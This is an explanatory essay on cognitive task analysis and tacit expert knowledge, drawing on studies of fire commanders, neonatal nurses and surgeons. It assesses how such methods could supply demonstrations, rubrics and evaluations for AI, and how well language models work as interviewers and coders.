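# Cognitive task analysis and tacit expert judgment as training and evaluation data for AI

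## What tacit judgment is and why AI builders want it

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of interview and observation methods for finding out what skilled people notice, judge and decide while they work. Psychologists first used it to train novices and design equipment. It matters to AI developers because they want models that can do skilled work, including work with the hands and senses, and the people who do such work well can put only part of what they know into words. An interviewer who asks the right question can bring out some of the rest, but some of it may never come out in an interview.

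To judge a sick child's circulation, a doctor may press on the skin until it turns pale, let go, and watch how fast the colour comes back. Doctors call this capillary refill. Slow refill suggests that too little blood is reaching the hands and feet, which can be a sign of sepsis, a response to infection that damages organs and can kill. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a project at Cincinnati Children's Hospital Medical Center in which a team interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior faculty, about real patients with sepsis. The interviews produced 23 incidents, and analysts searched each one for cues, the perceptible features the doctors had used to judge the situation. Capillary refill called for judgment, and different doctors assessed it in different ways, so the team drew up a separate inventory for it.

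Now suppose the chart reads "capillary refill delayed". Someone reading it later learns the doctor's conclusion but can't tell how hard the doctor pressed, what shade counted as returned colour, how cold the foot felt, or how much the doctor allowed for a chilly room. When the Cincinnati team turned its interviews into simulator training, it had trainees feel and see such signs for themselves. Staff wrapped the mannequin's hands and feet in ice before the session and showed videos and still images of skin for trainees to interpret.

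*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) has an even plainer example. It reports interviews with 19 neonatal intensive care nurses about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of low-birth-weight babies whose early signs are easy to mistake for an immature gut. The resulting list of cues includes an increase in girth, which anyone can check with a tape measure, and "look of the baby". Colour change, poor perfusion and change in activity are listed separately, so the "look" is presumably something beyond them, or some way of taking them in together. An experienced nurse knows what the entry means, but a new nurse learns from it only that there is something to look for.

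### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave this kind of knowledge its usual name, tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observes that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" and explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist has focal awareness of riding down the road and subsidiary awareness of the many small muscular acts that riding relies on. The cyclist's knowledge is tacit to the extent that the cyclist cannot say what those acts are. Similarly, people recognise an acquaintance at a glance, yet any description they give would fit millions of strangers.

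The two kinds of awareness also interfere with each other. A batsman who looks at the bat instead of the ball spoils his stroke. Having experts narrate their work as they do it carries the same risk, because attention to the parts of a performance can spoil the whole. Polanyi thought that much of medicine had this structure. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students cannot use the lists until they have practiced at the bedside under a teacher.

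Tacit knowledge shapes what a person does, but the person has not put it into words and perhaps cannot. Whether they could matters a good deal. Polanyi later summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", and the philosophical essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that this is ambiguous. It could mean that we cannot tell everything at any one moment, or that we could never tell some of it.

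Some of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge rest on things people can observe once they are identified, and others on things people cannot feel. In one experiment, psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones. Once someone had identified the right syllables, though, a person could readily observe them. In a related experiment, some subjects worked out what was bringing on the shocks and deliberately avoided them. Another group learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. The experimenters could detect it only by amplifying the muscle's electrical activity a million times. Polanyi calls this second kind of knowledge "unspecifiable in a stronger sense".

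The sociologist Harry Collins thought the word "tacit" covered too many things, so in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he divides tacit knowledge into three kinds.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it stays tacit "for no deep reason". People keep secrets, or it does not occur to the expert that the other person needs to be told. He calls the second situation "mismatched saliences". His example comes from early fieldwork in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser that already worked in the United States. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reports that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone, and that all those who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact and discussion.

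Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person can do with their body but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people pick it up by living in that society. Cycling through traffic draws on collective knowledge because the rider has to know how local road users behave and what they expect. Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can both become explicit in principle, while collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He also insists that all three usually occur together, so it is a mistake to assign a whole craft to one of them.

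### Omitted and inarticulable knowledge

For someone about to interview an expert, the simpler division between omitted and inarticulable knowledge matters more. Experts leave omitted knowledge out of an unprompted account but can state it when asked the right question. Inarticulable knowledge guides their performance, but they cannot state it even under skilled questioning.

An interview can recover only what people left out but are able to report, because a question just directs their attention to it. If they can't report something, further questions won't draw it out and may well produce a wrong answer instead. When questioned, the people in the shock experiment named the wrong syllables rather than saying "I don't know." Polanyi remarks that a cyclist can have an entirely wrong idea of how he keeps his balance and still keep cycling. A fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that the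 interviewer has found what drives the performance.

The nursing study seems to contain both kinds. Nursing textbooks of the time often listed the signs of the bowel disease without separating early signs from late ones. When questioned about particular babies they had cared for, the nurses could separate them and describe which combinations led them to act. One or two early gut signs made them watch more closely. Two or more, together with signs of infection, usually meant notifying a doctor or the charge nurse, and any late sign meant calling the doctor at once. All this was missing from the books. The nurses' list also included the "look of the baby", but didn't explain what that look was.

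The look may still be describable, since a better question might have broken it down into features. A failed interview shows only that this interviewer did not get the knowledge out, and nobody can tell from the transcript alone whether a more skilful one would have. Answering that question requires other evidence, such as experiments in which the investigator controls what people see and can check what they say against it.

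Collins's categories match this division only roughly. Most relational knowledge is omitted knowledge, except for secrets, which the expert could state but won't. Somatic knowledge is harder to place, because other people can sometimes spell out what the performer cannot. Polanyi, for example, gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle by steering towards the side of the fall, along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of tilt. No human rides by that formula, but a robot with fast enough reactions might, and for Collins this makes the skill "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that building such a robot does not change what a cyclist knows, and that Collins has slipped from analysing what people know to analysing the task.

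The objection seems right about the cyclist, who is the person an interviewer has to question. But someone building a machine has reason to side with Collins, because the machine does not need the cyclist's own account of balance if measurement can supply one that works.

### From task analysis to expert systems

The phrase "cognitive task analysis" (CTA) appeared in the late 1970s, by Militello's account, among researchers who wanted to help novices think more like experts. Machines were taking over physical and repetitive jobs and leaving people with the parts that needed thought. Industry's existing task analysis was of limited help because it mostly recorded observable behaviour, whereas CTA examined the thinking behind it. Researchers have since described more than a hundred CTA methods. The best established is the critical decision method (CDM), an interview that goes over one difficult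 past incident several times.

Computer scientists meanwhile ran into the same problem when they built expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's reasoning, typically as a large set of rules. These programs boomed in the 1980s. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, writes that programmers usually interviewed experts, tried to extract their knowledge, and wrote it up as code. The work was slow. The builders of DENDRAL, a pioneering chemistry program, recall in *Knowledge Engineering* that putting specialist knowledge into a program was a bottleneck from the start. Part of the trouble was the software itself. Early DENDRAL kept the atomic weight of carbon inside a function, and a programmer had to rewrite the function whenever a new element or isotope came along. Better software could fix that, but not the difficulty experts had in stating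 their rules.

Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, argued that there was a more basic problem than slow interviewing. In their view, a catalogue of facts, rules and procedures does not add up to expertise, any more than phonetic rules, syntax and vocabulary add up to fluency in a language. Expertise also tends to show in rare cases, which textbooks don't cover. They noticed a bias in who gets interviewed, too. The most senior people are often too busy, and less talkative experts may avoid a long interview even when they are the best qualified. Their remedy was the CDM, which Klein's own company had developed, so the report is partly advocacy. Their point about talkative experts still holds, and it applies equally to a firm recruiting specialists to produce training data today.

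With neural networks, experts no longer have to write down rules. Collins explains that a network makes guesses, some form of supervision confirms or rejects them, and the network then adjusts its internal weights so that better guesses become more likely. Someone or something still has to supply the examples and decide which guesses were good.

Large language models learn mostly from text, where tacit knowledge is scarcest. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) discuss a survey in which Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a professionally written paper from the fringe of their field and asked whether they would follow it up. The physicists said they would not, and their reasons included never having heard of the journal or the author, and what the list calls "tacit aspects of style". Collins and Thorne argue that physicists develop this kind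 of judgment mostly in conversation within closed groups of experts, which language models "cannot or do not currently access". Their argument leaves open what a model could learn if somebody recorded the missing material, and AI builders are now, in effect, asking experts to help them record it.

### Demonstrations, rubrics and evals

What builders want from experts comes mainly in three forms, and each makes a different demand on the person supplying it.

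A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task, which developers use to train a model to do the same. The expert does not have to explain anything, so in principle a demonstration can capture knowledge that the expert cannot put into words as easily as any other kind. It can even capture things that nobody knows. In the early days of the gas laser, scientists did not necessarily realise that the electrical inductance of one connecting lead mattered, but they copied existing designs that had a short lead, and their lasers worked. Scientists who did not realise this could not have explained it in an interview. However, copying preserves incidental details as well as essential ones, and a single recording does not show which are which.

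A demonstration also records only what the sensors picked up. Polanyi describes how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs and recognised him only in a film of the man walking about. The photographs lacked whatever Fuchs was relying on. Similarly, a video of a doctor examining a child shows the doctor's hand closing around the child's foot but doesn't record that the foot is cold.

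A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, by which someone scores a performance or product. Knowledge that experts can't put into words causes the most trouble here, because a rubric needs stated criteria. "Look of the baby" could go into a rubric, but only a grader who could already recognize what the nurse saw could apply it. Even a criterion that sounds exact may depend on an unstated judgment. The physicists ignored the fringe paper partly because its journal and author list were incestuous, with the same people citing one another. Collins and Thorne grant that one could build an index of self-citation to capture this, but they doubt that anyone would know where to set the threshold.

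The alternative to a rubric is a holistic rating, a single overall judgment of quality without adding up separate criteria. The Cincinnati team scored its simulated sepsis cases with both a checklist and a holistic rating. A higher holistic rating was associated with about four times the odds that the doctor had recognised sepsis (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 10.0). A higher checklist score was associated with 1.8 times the odds (0.9 to 3.6), an interval compatible with no association. This is only weak evidence that the checklist missed something, because the intervals overlap and a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other.

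An eval is a test of what an AI system can do or how well it does it. Its makers need to be able to defend the right answer when a capable system disagrees with the key. They don't need the expert's reasons if something else supports the answer. Sometimes they know the answer because they wrote the case. The Cincinnati team wrote its own cases and included one without sepsis so that "sepsis" would not always be correct. The answer can also come from what happened later. The nurses described babies whose disease they had correctly suspected, others where their hunch was wrong, and others whose early signs they had missed, and each baby's outcome showed which it was.

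A defensible answer key isn't enough to make a good test. Doctors recognised the condition in 19 of 54 runs of the sepsis cases. The experts' odds of recognising it were 2.6 times the novices', but the interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the test may not have separated the two groups.

In craft work, there is often no later event that shows whether a judgment was right. Collins says that a machine can take over much of a master baker's work, but that judging how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal is collective knowledge. The answer key for a test of that judgment has to come from members of the community whose standard it is, and it may need revising when their standard changes.

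## Field interviews about difficult incidents

In a critical decision method (CDM) interview, an expert spends up to two hours going back over one hard case from their own work. Militello thinks starting from such a case helps experts describe accurately and in detail what they would otherwise struggle to put into words. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the method in the 1980s while interviewing officers who command crews at city fires and wildfires. They later used it with paramedics, tank platoon leaders, design engineers and others.

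### The steps of the interview

The interviewer first helps the expert choose an incident. Klein and MacGregor looked for incidents, usually from the previous three months, in which experience had mattered and a less experienced person might have failed. They also looked for mistakes, which they considered good evidence of how people use what they know.

The expert then tells the whole story while the interviewer listens, takes notes and asks only for clarification. Klein and MacGregor found that officers cooperated more when the interviewer began by listening rather than interrogating. Letting the officer speak first also keeps the interviewer's ideas about what matters out of the first account.

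Next they go back over the story and build a timeline of what happened, how long it took, and what information the expert had at each decision. The expert usually draws a map as well. Going over the same events from a second angle brings back details left out of the first telling. Psychologists have used the same idea to question eyewitnesses.

The third pass takes up most of the interview. The interviewer works through the timeline and stops wherever the expert's reading of the situation changed or someone could have acted differently. Klein and MacGregor list eight kinds of question, which they call probes.

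| Probe | What the interviewer asks about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision options | Other ways to read the situation or act | Whether to rescue someone with a harness, a strap or a ladder belt |
| Cues | Mainly sensory information that affected the expert's understanding | The colour of smoke as a sign of how hot the fire was |
| Causal factors | What was driving events | Roof construction, which affected whether crews could go up |
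| Goal shifts | Radical changes in the expert's assessment | Realising that a fire was past putting out and the residents had to leave |
| Analogues | Earlier incidents that resembled this one | A billboard that fell into the street when its supports burned, which led a commander to move a crowd back |
| Errors | Misjudgments the expert admits | A tank cadet's poor lookout position, chosen without a sense of what the enemy could see |
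| Hypotheticals | Things that might have happened | What would have followed if a wildfire crew had not acted |
| Desired data | Information the expert wanted and lacked | More exact enemy positions |

Klein and MacGregor sort what these probes recover into five kinds of knowledge: rules and scripts, perceptual discriminations, conceptual patterns, analogies, and judgments of how typical a case is. Questions about errors recover four of the five, more than any other probe. But Klein and MacGregor define only the cues probe in sensory terms, so how much an interviewer learns about perception depends heavily on how patiently they ask about it. Some of their own projects left perception out. They needed it to learn how paramedics recognise heart attack victims, but had no interest in it when they interviewed information systems staff.

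The interviewer also asks about novices. One question for the wildfire commanders was "How might a less experienced officer have behaved differently?" Such questions are a good way to draw out knowledge that experts leave out of their accounts. An officer may no longer notice that he checks the roof before sending men onto it, but picturing a recruit who skips the check may remind him.

### Recognition-primed decisions

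Klein and his colleagues designed these questions around a particular theory of how experts decide. The standard prescription at the time came from decision analysis. It tells the decision maker to list every possible action and every outcome each might have, put a value on each outcome, and choose the action with the highest expected value. For an action a with possible outcomes o, that is

EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

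where p(o | a) is the probability of the outcome given the action and v(o) is its value. A commander outside a burning building has no time for this. Klein's group found that experts in the field rarely reported considering more than one option at all.

Their alternative, the recognition-primed decision model, starts with the expert recognising a familiar type of situation. They then know what they can achieve, which cues to watch, what to expect next and what people usually do about it. In the simplest version, the expert takes the usual action. For example, a commander realises that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor of an apartment building and calls a second alarm. With a little more time, the expert may first imagine carrying out the action to see whether it would work.

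In the most complex version, the expert considers options one at a time. Klein and MacGregor describe a commander who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He thought of the usual harness, saw that it wouldn't work, and rejected a second standard piece of equipment. He then thought of a ladder belt, pictured the rescue and went ahead without comparing the three options side by side.

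The evidence for the model comes largely from the same kind of interview that the model is supposed to justify. An officer who briefly weighed two options and then forgot one would give the same account as an officer who only considered one. Still, the model explains why experts can act well without being able to give their reasons. This makes interviewing them difficult, because an expert who recognised the situation at a glance may have no chain of reasoning to report.

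Klein and MacGregor write that cues were "particularly difficult" to obtain for recognitional decisions because those cues were less accessible to consciousness. Cues were easier to obtain when the officer had been under less time pressure and had been able to deliberate. Klein and MacGregor add that virtually every other elicitation method has the same problem, which is probably true.

This problem partly explains their choice of incidents. They argue that routine knowledge has become "automatic and unconscious", so asking experts about it yields little. Asking about a wholly new problem is no more useful, because nobody is an expert in it. They therefore chose cases that were unusual enough to challenge experts but still drew on their experience.

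Asking about difficult incidents is a sensible way to find things experts can talk about, but it means that the critical decision method (CDM) collects the least data on the work experts have practised most. That may not matter much for fire commanders, since the unusual fires are the ones that kill people. It matters more in a craft such as pottery, where a potter centres clay many times a day and most of the skill is in doing it without incident. An interview about the day a large pot collapsed might reveal a lot about diagnosing faults but very little about how the clay feels when it is centred.

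Klein and MacGregor warn that experts recall vivid and recent events more easily, which can affect which events they choose to describe. A test built from these incidents may therefore include some kinds more or less often than they occur at work.

### What the interviews produce

After the interview, analysts reconstruct the story and mark the points where the expert could have acted differently. They also compile a critical cue inventory, a list of the information and perceptual cues the expert used to assess the situation. Klein and MacGregor developed a checklist for city fires from such an inventory. It includes the colour, amount and toxicity of the smoke, and the building's type, materials, age and special architectural features. It also includes how fast the fire is changing, wind speed and direction, and whether elderly or disabled people are inside.

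A new officer could learn from this list to look at the colour of the smoke, but not what each colour means or how to tell two greys apart through a dirty windscreen at night. Like "look of the baby", most of its entries give a cue without explaining how to tell one case from another.

Klein and MacGregor considered their paramedic study the strongest use of a cue inventory up to then. The inventory listed the cues for recognising heart attack victims, including cues that came before the standard symptoms. It became the basis for a videotape to train perceptual discrimination, which let trainees see the cues that the interviews had identified.

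They also valued the stories themselves. They once wrote short case studies of data analysts for a sponsor that was considering building an expert system. Once the sponsor understood what the analysts did, it dropped the plan.

*BC Protocol* (2026), which proposes using dialogue between two experts to produce training data for language models, groups CDM with other methods of the expert systems era. It describes them all as designed to produce if-then rules, whereas language models need reasoning in natural language. This is unfair to CDM, because Klein and MacGregor objected to methods that forced experts' knowledge into a form convenient for expert systems, and the product they found most vivid was a story.

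The more serious difficulty is that *BC Protocol* instead aims for reasoning that is natural, complete and dense with information. If the recognition-primed model is even roughly right, a complete chain of reasoning is the wrong thing to ask for in many expert decisions. The commander at the laundry chute fire could no doubt supply one, but it might be a good argument for calling a second alarm without describing how he came to call it.

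### Neonatal nurses

Nursing provided some of the best-known evidence for CDM. In the title of a 1993 paper, Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter describe the method as a technique for getting "concrete assessment indicators" from the intuition of neonatal intensive care nurses. Under the related grant, listed in the research grant database Grantome, researchers planned to summarise interviews with highly proficient nurses in a "Nursing Decision Profile" and have experienced and novice nurses evaluate it. Militello reports that an independent sample of nurses judged findings from this line of work accurate, useful and specific, and that the findings included aspects of nursing expertise missing from existing training materials.

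The 1995 study of necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature babies, shows how analysts turn interviews into a list of cues. Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals. Managers had nominated 14 of them as experts in patient assessment, and these nurses averaged ten years in neonatal intensive care. The other five had one to three years there. Analysts divided each incident into segments wherever the nurse's assessment of the baby changed. For each of the 117 segments, they noted which cues the nurse mentioned and how worried she was.

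The study distinguished early signs from late ones by counting the cues at each of four levels of concern. An increase in girth, for example, came up in 29 per cent of segments at the first level, 45 per cent at the second, 44 per cent at the third and 19 per cent at the fourth. This pattern emerged from many separate accounts of particular babies, so no nurse had to state that girth is an early sign. That is an advantage over asking an expert for general rules.

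Surprisingly, the experienced and less experienced nurses described much the same strategies. Militello suggests that the second group wasn't inexperienced enough, since all of them had at least two years of nursing behind them. That may be right, and five people is a small group in any case. Alternatively, the interviews may have recovered the part of the skill that nurses can put into words, which they might learn within two years, and missed the part that takes ten years to learn. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure how well either group recognised the disease.

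### Simpler interviews for beginners

CDM takes practice. New interviewers struggle to find a suitable incident and to finish the timeline before they start probing, and they end up with a lot of unstructured notes. The US Navy wanted a method its own instructors and course designers could use, so Militello led a two-and-a-half-year project to develop Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA), a set of three shorter interviews.

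In the first interview, the task diagram, the expert takes about 20 minutes to break a job into three to six steps and say which of them need difficult thinking. In the second, the knowledge audit, the interviewer asks for a series of short examples instead of searching for one rich incident. Each prompt covers a known aspect of expertise, such as spotting anomalies, improvising or making allowances for faulty equipment. For every example, the interviewer asks what cues and strategies the expert used and why a novice would find it hard. In the third, the simulation interview, the interviewer supplies a scenario, which can be a page of text or a full simulator. The expert works through it and then answers questions like those in CDM about each major event.

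Militello tested the set with 23 psychology graduate students who had never done cognitive task analysis. After a six-hour workshop, 12 of them interviewed firefighters and 11 interviewed naval electronic warfare technicians. The students then turned what they learned into training materials. Subject experts and cognitive psychologists rated the results without knowing which interview group a student had been in. Militello concludes that the students gathered accurate, relevant, job-specific information that was mostly about thinking.

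This is good evidence that beginners can collect usable material after a day's training, but it doesn't show that they collected most of what was there to find. The raters judged only what the students brought back, and Militello's summary gives no figures comparing it with the results of an ordinary interview or of a full CDM interview by a specialist.

ACTA has since spread to fields as different as rugby and submarine watchkeeping. In *From Junior to Senior* (2026), researchers used it to ask senior software engineers to break down jobs such as debugging and say which parts required judgment and which they could hand to an AI tool. The researchers used the answers to choose a debugging task that should show the differences between junior and senior engineers. An eval builder could borrow this approach, because choosing a revealing task is easier for experts than explaining how they do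 it, and those who can't say what they notice may still know which case a beginner would get wrong.

A simulated incident also gives the researcher a record of what actually happened, which CDM lacks. Militello, Salwei and colleagues (2023) adapted the approach for a study in which 102 anesthesiologists worked through four high-fidelity simulated emergencies and gave an interview after each. Standardising that many interviews was one of the practical problems. When researchers can't simulate the work, a recording of it can provide some of the same evidence. In video-cued recall, which researchers have used with surgeons, the interviewer plays back the expert's own performance and pauses it to ask what they were noticing. The recording shows the order of events, but it can't show whether the surgeon had a given thought during the operation or while watching the recording.

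### Stable accounts and accurate ones

The usual evidence that CDM is reliable comes from repeat interviews. Militello cites research from 1987 in which people described their incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview, which suggests that experts don't make up a new story for each interviewer.

But an account can stay the same across interviews and still be wrong. Klein and MacGregor say that people remember critical incidents well partly because they have since thought about and discussed them. That habit would also make a mistaken account stable. A fire commander who wrongly believes that the colour of the smoke warned him will say so in two interviews held months apart, and by the second he may be remembering his earlier account as much as the fire itself.

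Researchers also check whether two analysts find the same things in a transcript. In the 1995 nursing study, two people independently coded 24 of the 117 segments. Militello measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.81 for the cues and 0.82 for the nurse's level of concern, but only 0.50 for what she did. The cue figure means that two readers could agree on what a nurse said she noticed, but coding can't establish whether she noticed it at the time or whether it affected her judgment.

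Defenders of the method reply that measures of reliability and validity designed for experiments are hard to apply to qualitative work. They point instead to content validity, which is how well the material covers what the job involves, so the independent nurses' judgment matters to them. If a cue is missing from the textbooks but other nurses recognise it as soon as they read it, it is very likely something nurses already knew but had not written down.

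The reply is convincing for that kind of knowledge but much weaker for other kinds. Nurses who trained on the same wards may share a mistaken theory of what alerts them. They can also judge only the items on the list. Anything that none of them can put into words will be missing from it, and nobody reading the list will notice.

### Language models as interviewers and coders

CDM needs a skilled interviewer, up to two hours of each expert's time, and many more hours of analysis, so researchers have begun to ask how much of this work a language model could do.

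In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview with either a person or a model about times when they had needed help with their studies. In roughly the same time, the model asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 per cent more text from the students. Only students interviewed by the model skipped questions. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale and found no detectable difference, but with so few students the true difference could be as large as three quarters of a point.

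The model was small by current standards, with seven billion parameters, and a leading model would probably do better. The human interviewers were trained but weren't experts, so a CDM specialist might also do better. The subject matter is a bigger limitation, because students already have words for what happened when they asked a tutor for help. The experiment didn't test whether a model can get a nurse to explain "look of the baby" in more definite terms.

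*Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) comes closer to the skill involved. It describes an AI interviewer for Descriptive Experience Sampling, a demanding method for getting people to describe moments of their inner life. The researchers built the interviewer with the method's founder. They fed the model the participants' side of existing expert interviews and compared its choice of strategy at each point with the human interviewer's. The founder also reviewed transcripts and corrected the model where it misunderstood the method. The team had to turn the founder's judgment into explicit scoring criteria, so building the interviewer itself meant dealing with the problem of tacit expertise. The replay test is limited because the participants had been answering the human's questions. It can show that the model would have made a similar move, but not what a participant would have said in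 response.

Users seem fairly comfortable with AI interviewers. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 43 of 66 respondents indicated that the AI had kept the interview on topic. It also warns that the AI's summaries may omit, reorganise or alter details, and that researchers shouldn't treat them as transcripts. This is a serious fault when studying tacit knowledge, because an expert's hesitation or odd choice of word may be the only sign that there is more to ask about, and a summary is likely to remove it.

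"AI-led interview" can also mean an interview in which the AI answers as the expert. In *Investigating Knowledge Elicitation Automation with Large Language Models*, van den Bent, Pernisch and Schlobach (2025) put questions based on ACTA to ChatGPT instead of a human expert, and found this faster than interviewing people. The comparison involved only two human experts, and the journal rejected the paper. The speed doesn't matter here, because a model has no unrecorded experience of the job to draw on.

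Models have done reasonably well at analysing transcripts, with some errors. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) tested seven models on transcripts of people talking while they solved problems, a method that gives tighter control than CDM but doesn't use real incidents. Every model agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, though the researchers judged the results close enough to be informative. Those models are now well behind the best. *Comparison of human and AI-driven interview data analysis in industrial work context* reports that the later ChatGPT 5 Pro reached largely the same key findings as human analysts, but attached one participant's comment to the wrong technology. In a cue inventory, the same kind of error could link a warning sign to the wrong machine.

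None of these studies compared the cues a model recovers by running CDM interviews with experts to those a human interviewer recovers. Another approach skips the interview and has the model study what experts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o examples of how novice and expert maths tutors responded to children's mistakes and had it write out the experts' decision steps. They gave these steps to about 90 people with no experience of tutoring maths, and gave a similar group of about 90 a three-step framework that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. Both groups then wrote replies to children's mistakes. The group given the model's steps came closer to the experts' scores than the other group did.

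Cho and colleagues take this as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. It shows that the interviews left out something useful, but the tutors might have described the same steps if asked about particular children and what a novice would have said. The model also had an advantage that it would lose in most physical work, because a text chat transcript contains the tutor's entire reply.

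## Counts of what experts leave out

Cho and colleagues' result suggests that interviews with expert tutors had missed something useful, but it does not measure how much. Surgical educators have tried to count what experts leave out, and the figure people repeat is 70 per cent. In *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019) write that medical experts explaining a procedure to novices typically fail to describe about that share of the decisions it requires. They attribute the omissions to experience that is mostly unconscious.

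Figures of that size come from a few very small studies of surgeons by overlapping groups of researchers, so they don't establish a general fact about experts. They are much better evidence that experts forget to mention things than that experts cannot put them into words.

### Three surgical procedures

A cricothyrotomy is an emergency operation in which a doctor cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports how three experts at the University of Southern California taught it. The researchers videotaped and transcribed the lessons, then interviewed the same experts using CTA. They also recruited three more surgeons for CTA and compiled a "gold standard" list of 46 items: 14 pieces of clinical knowledge, 27 actions and 5 decisions.

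The experts' lessons left out an average of 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions on the list. The experts explained how to perform only 13 per cent of the actions, or three or four of the 27.

The 73 per cent is close to the popular claim, but the list had only five decisions, so mentioning one more would have cut a surgeon's omission rate by 20 percentage points. Over all 46 items, the lessons left out about 60 per cent.

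The interviews produced the more useful result. Before the interviewer started probing, the experts described an average of 20 of the 46 items, or 44 per cent. With CTA questions they reached 31, or 66 per cent. So the questions brought out roughly 11 of the 26 items that an expert had left out, which makes those 11 omitted knowledge in the plainest sense. (Zehnder and colleagues describe this as 22 per cent more steps. It is 22 percentage points, or about half as many steps again.)

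Even with prompting, the average expert never mentioned about 15 items on the list. Those items could also be put into words, since they were listed only because some surgeon had described them. Some may not have been omissions, because surgeons work differently and a list that pools several surgeons' accounts may include steps that one of them never takes.

In an earlier study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) videotaped three colorectal surgeons, each teaching one colonoscopy to a junior resident who was only watching. They told the surgeons to think aloud and to be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory and added anything they thought they had missed. An investigator then reviewed the tapes, interviewed the surgeons with probe questions, and used their answers to draw up a list of 26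 essential steps and a list of decisions. The researchers reported separate scores for each surgeon, based on what the surgeon said while teaching.

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained | Decisions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others. The percentages fit 16, which would mean that the surgeons mentioned seven, four and six decisions. They therefore left out between 57 and 75 per cent. That range includes the popular figure but is too wide to support treating it as a constant. Surgeon C mentioned more steps than Surgeon B but explained fewer. With only one lesson per surgeon, it is impossible to tell whether that difference comes from the surgeon, the resident or the patient.

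The third study is the most likely source of the round number. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury to the main artery of the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five described it with visual aids and surgical instruments at hand. The researchers gave a CTA interview to only one surgeon, chosen at random, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting protocol.

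The unaided surgeons omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps. Clark and colleagues also report that CTA was about 70 per cent more complete and accurate than the other two methods, which is a separate measure from the omission rate. Surgeons described the steps more completely when they had the instruments, so it may be worth letting experts handle their tools even when the aim is only to record what they say.

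One CTA interview is too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the surgeon. The researchers chose the surgeon at random, so they couldn't pick whoever explained things best, but they could still have drawn that person by chance. The scoring may be a worse problem. If the approved protocol also served as the answer key, all ten surgeons were marked against the CTA surgeon's own account, which would favor that surgeon.

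### What the list leaves out

In the cricothyrotomy and colonoscopy studies, researchers scored transcripts, so surgeons got credit only for what they said. A surgeon who slowly turned the scope and said "like this" would have taught the resident something but received no credit for explaining it. The low scores for "how to" therefore partly reflect how much surgeons teach with their hands. People who collect demonstrations may be able to recover some of what the transcript misses from the video.

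An expert might also leave out some colonoscopy steps, such as obtaining informed consent, checking that the equipment works and lubricating the scope, because they seem too obvious to mention. Sullivan and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking the surgeons to be thorough, and all three had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers. Even so, the surgeons may not have forgotten every step they left out.

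Sullivan and colleagues go further, writing that experts omit steps because they have "literally lost access" to the behaviour and decisions involved. But their list of steps came from interviews with the same three surgeons. If the surgeons had lost access to a step, they couldn't have supplied it an hour or a week later, however good the questions were, so they had lost only the habit of mentioning it.

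The main flaw in all such counts is that they exclude knowledge no expert can state. The percentage omitted is the number of items an expert failed to mention divided by the total number on a list, and the list contains only what experts managed to say. The percentage would therefore be the same whether knowledge that experts can't state made up none of the skill or most of it. Shadbolt, in *Eliciting Expertise*, gives skill at recognising patterns as an example of what interviews may miss because experts can't put it into words.

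The list can also include steps that nobody uses. Shadbolt says experts commonly make a valid decision and then give a spurious justification for it. If an analyst records that justification as a step, every other expert loses marks for omitting it.

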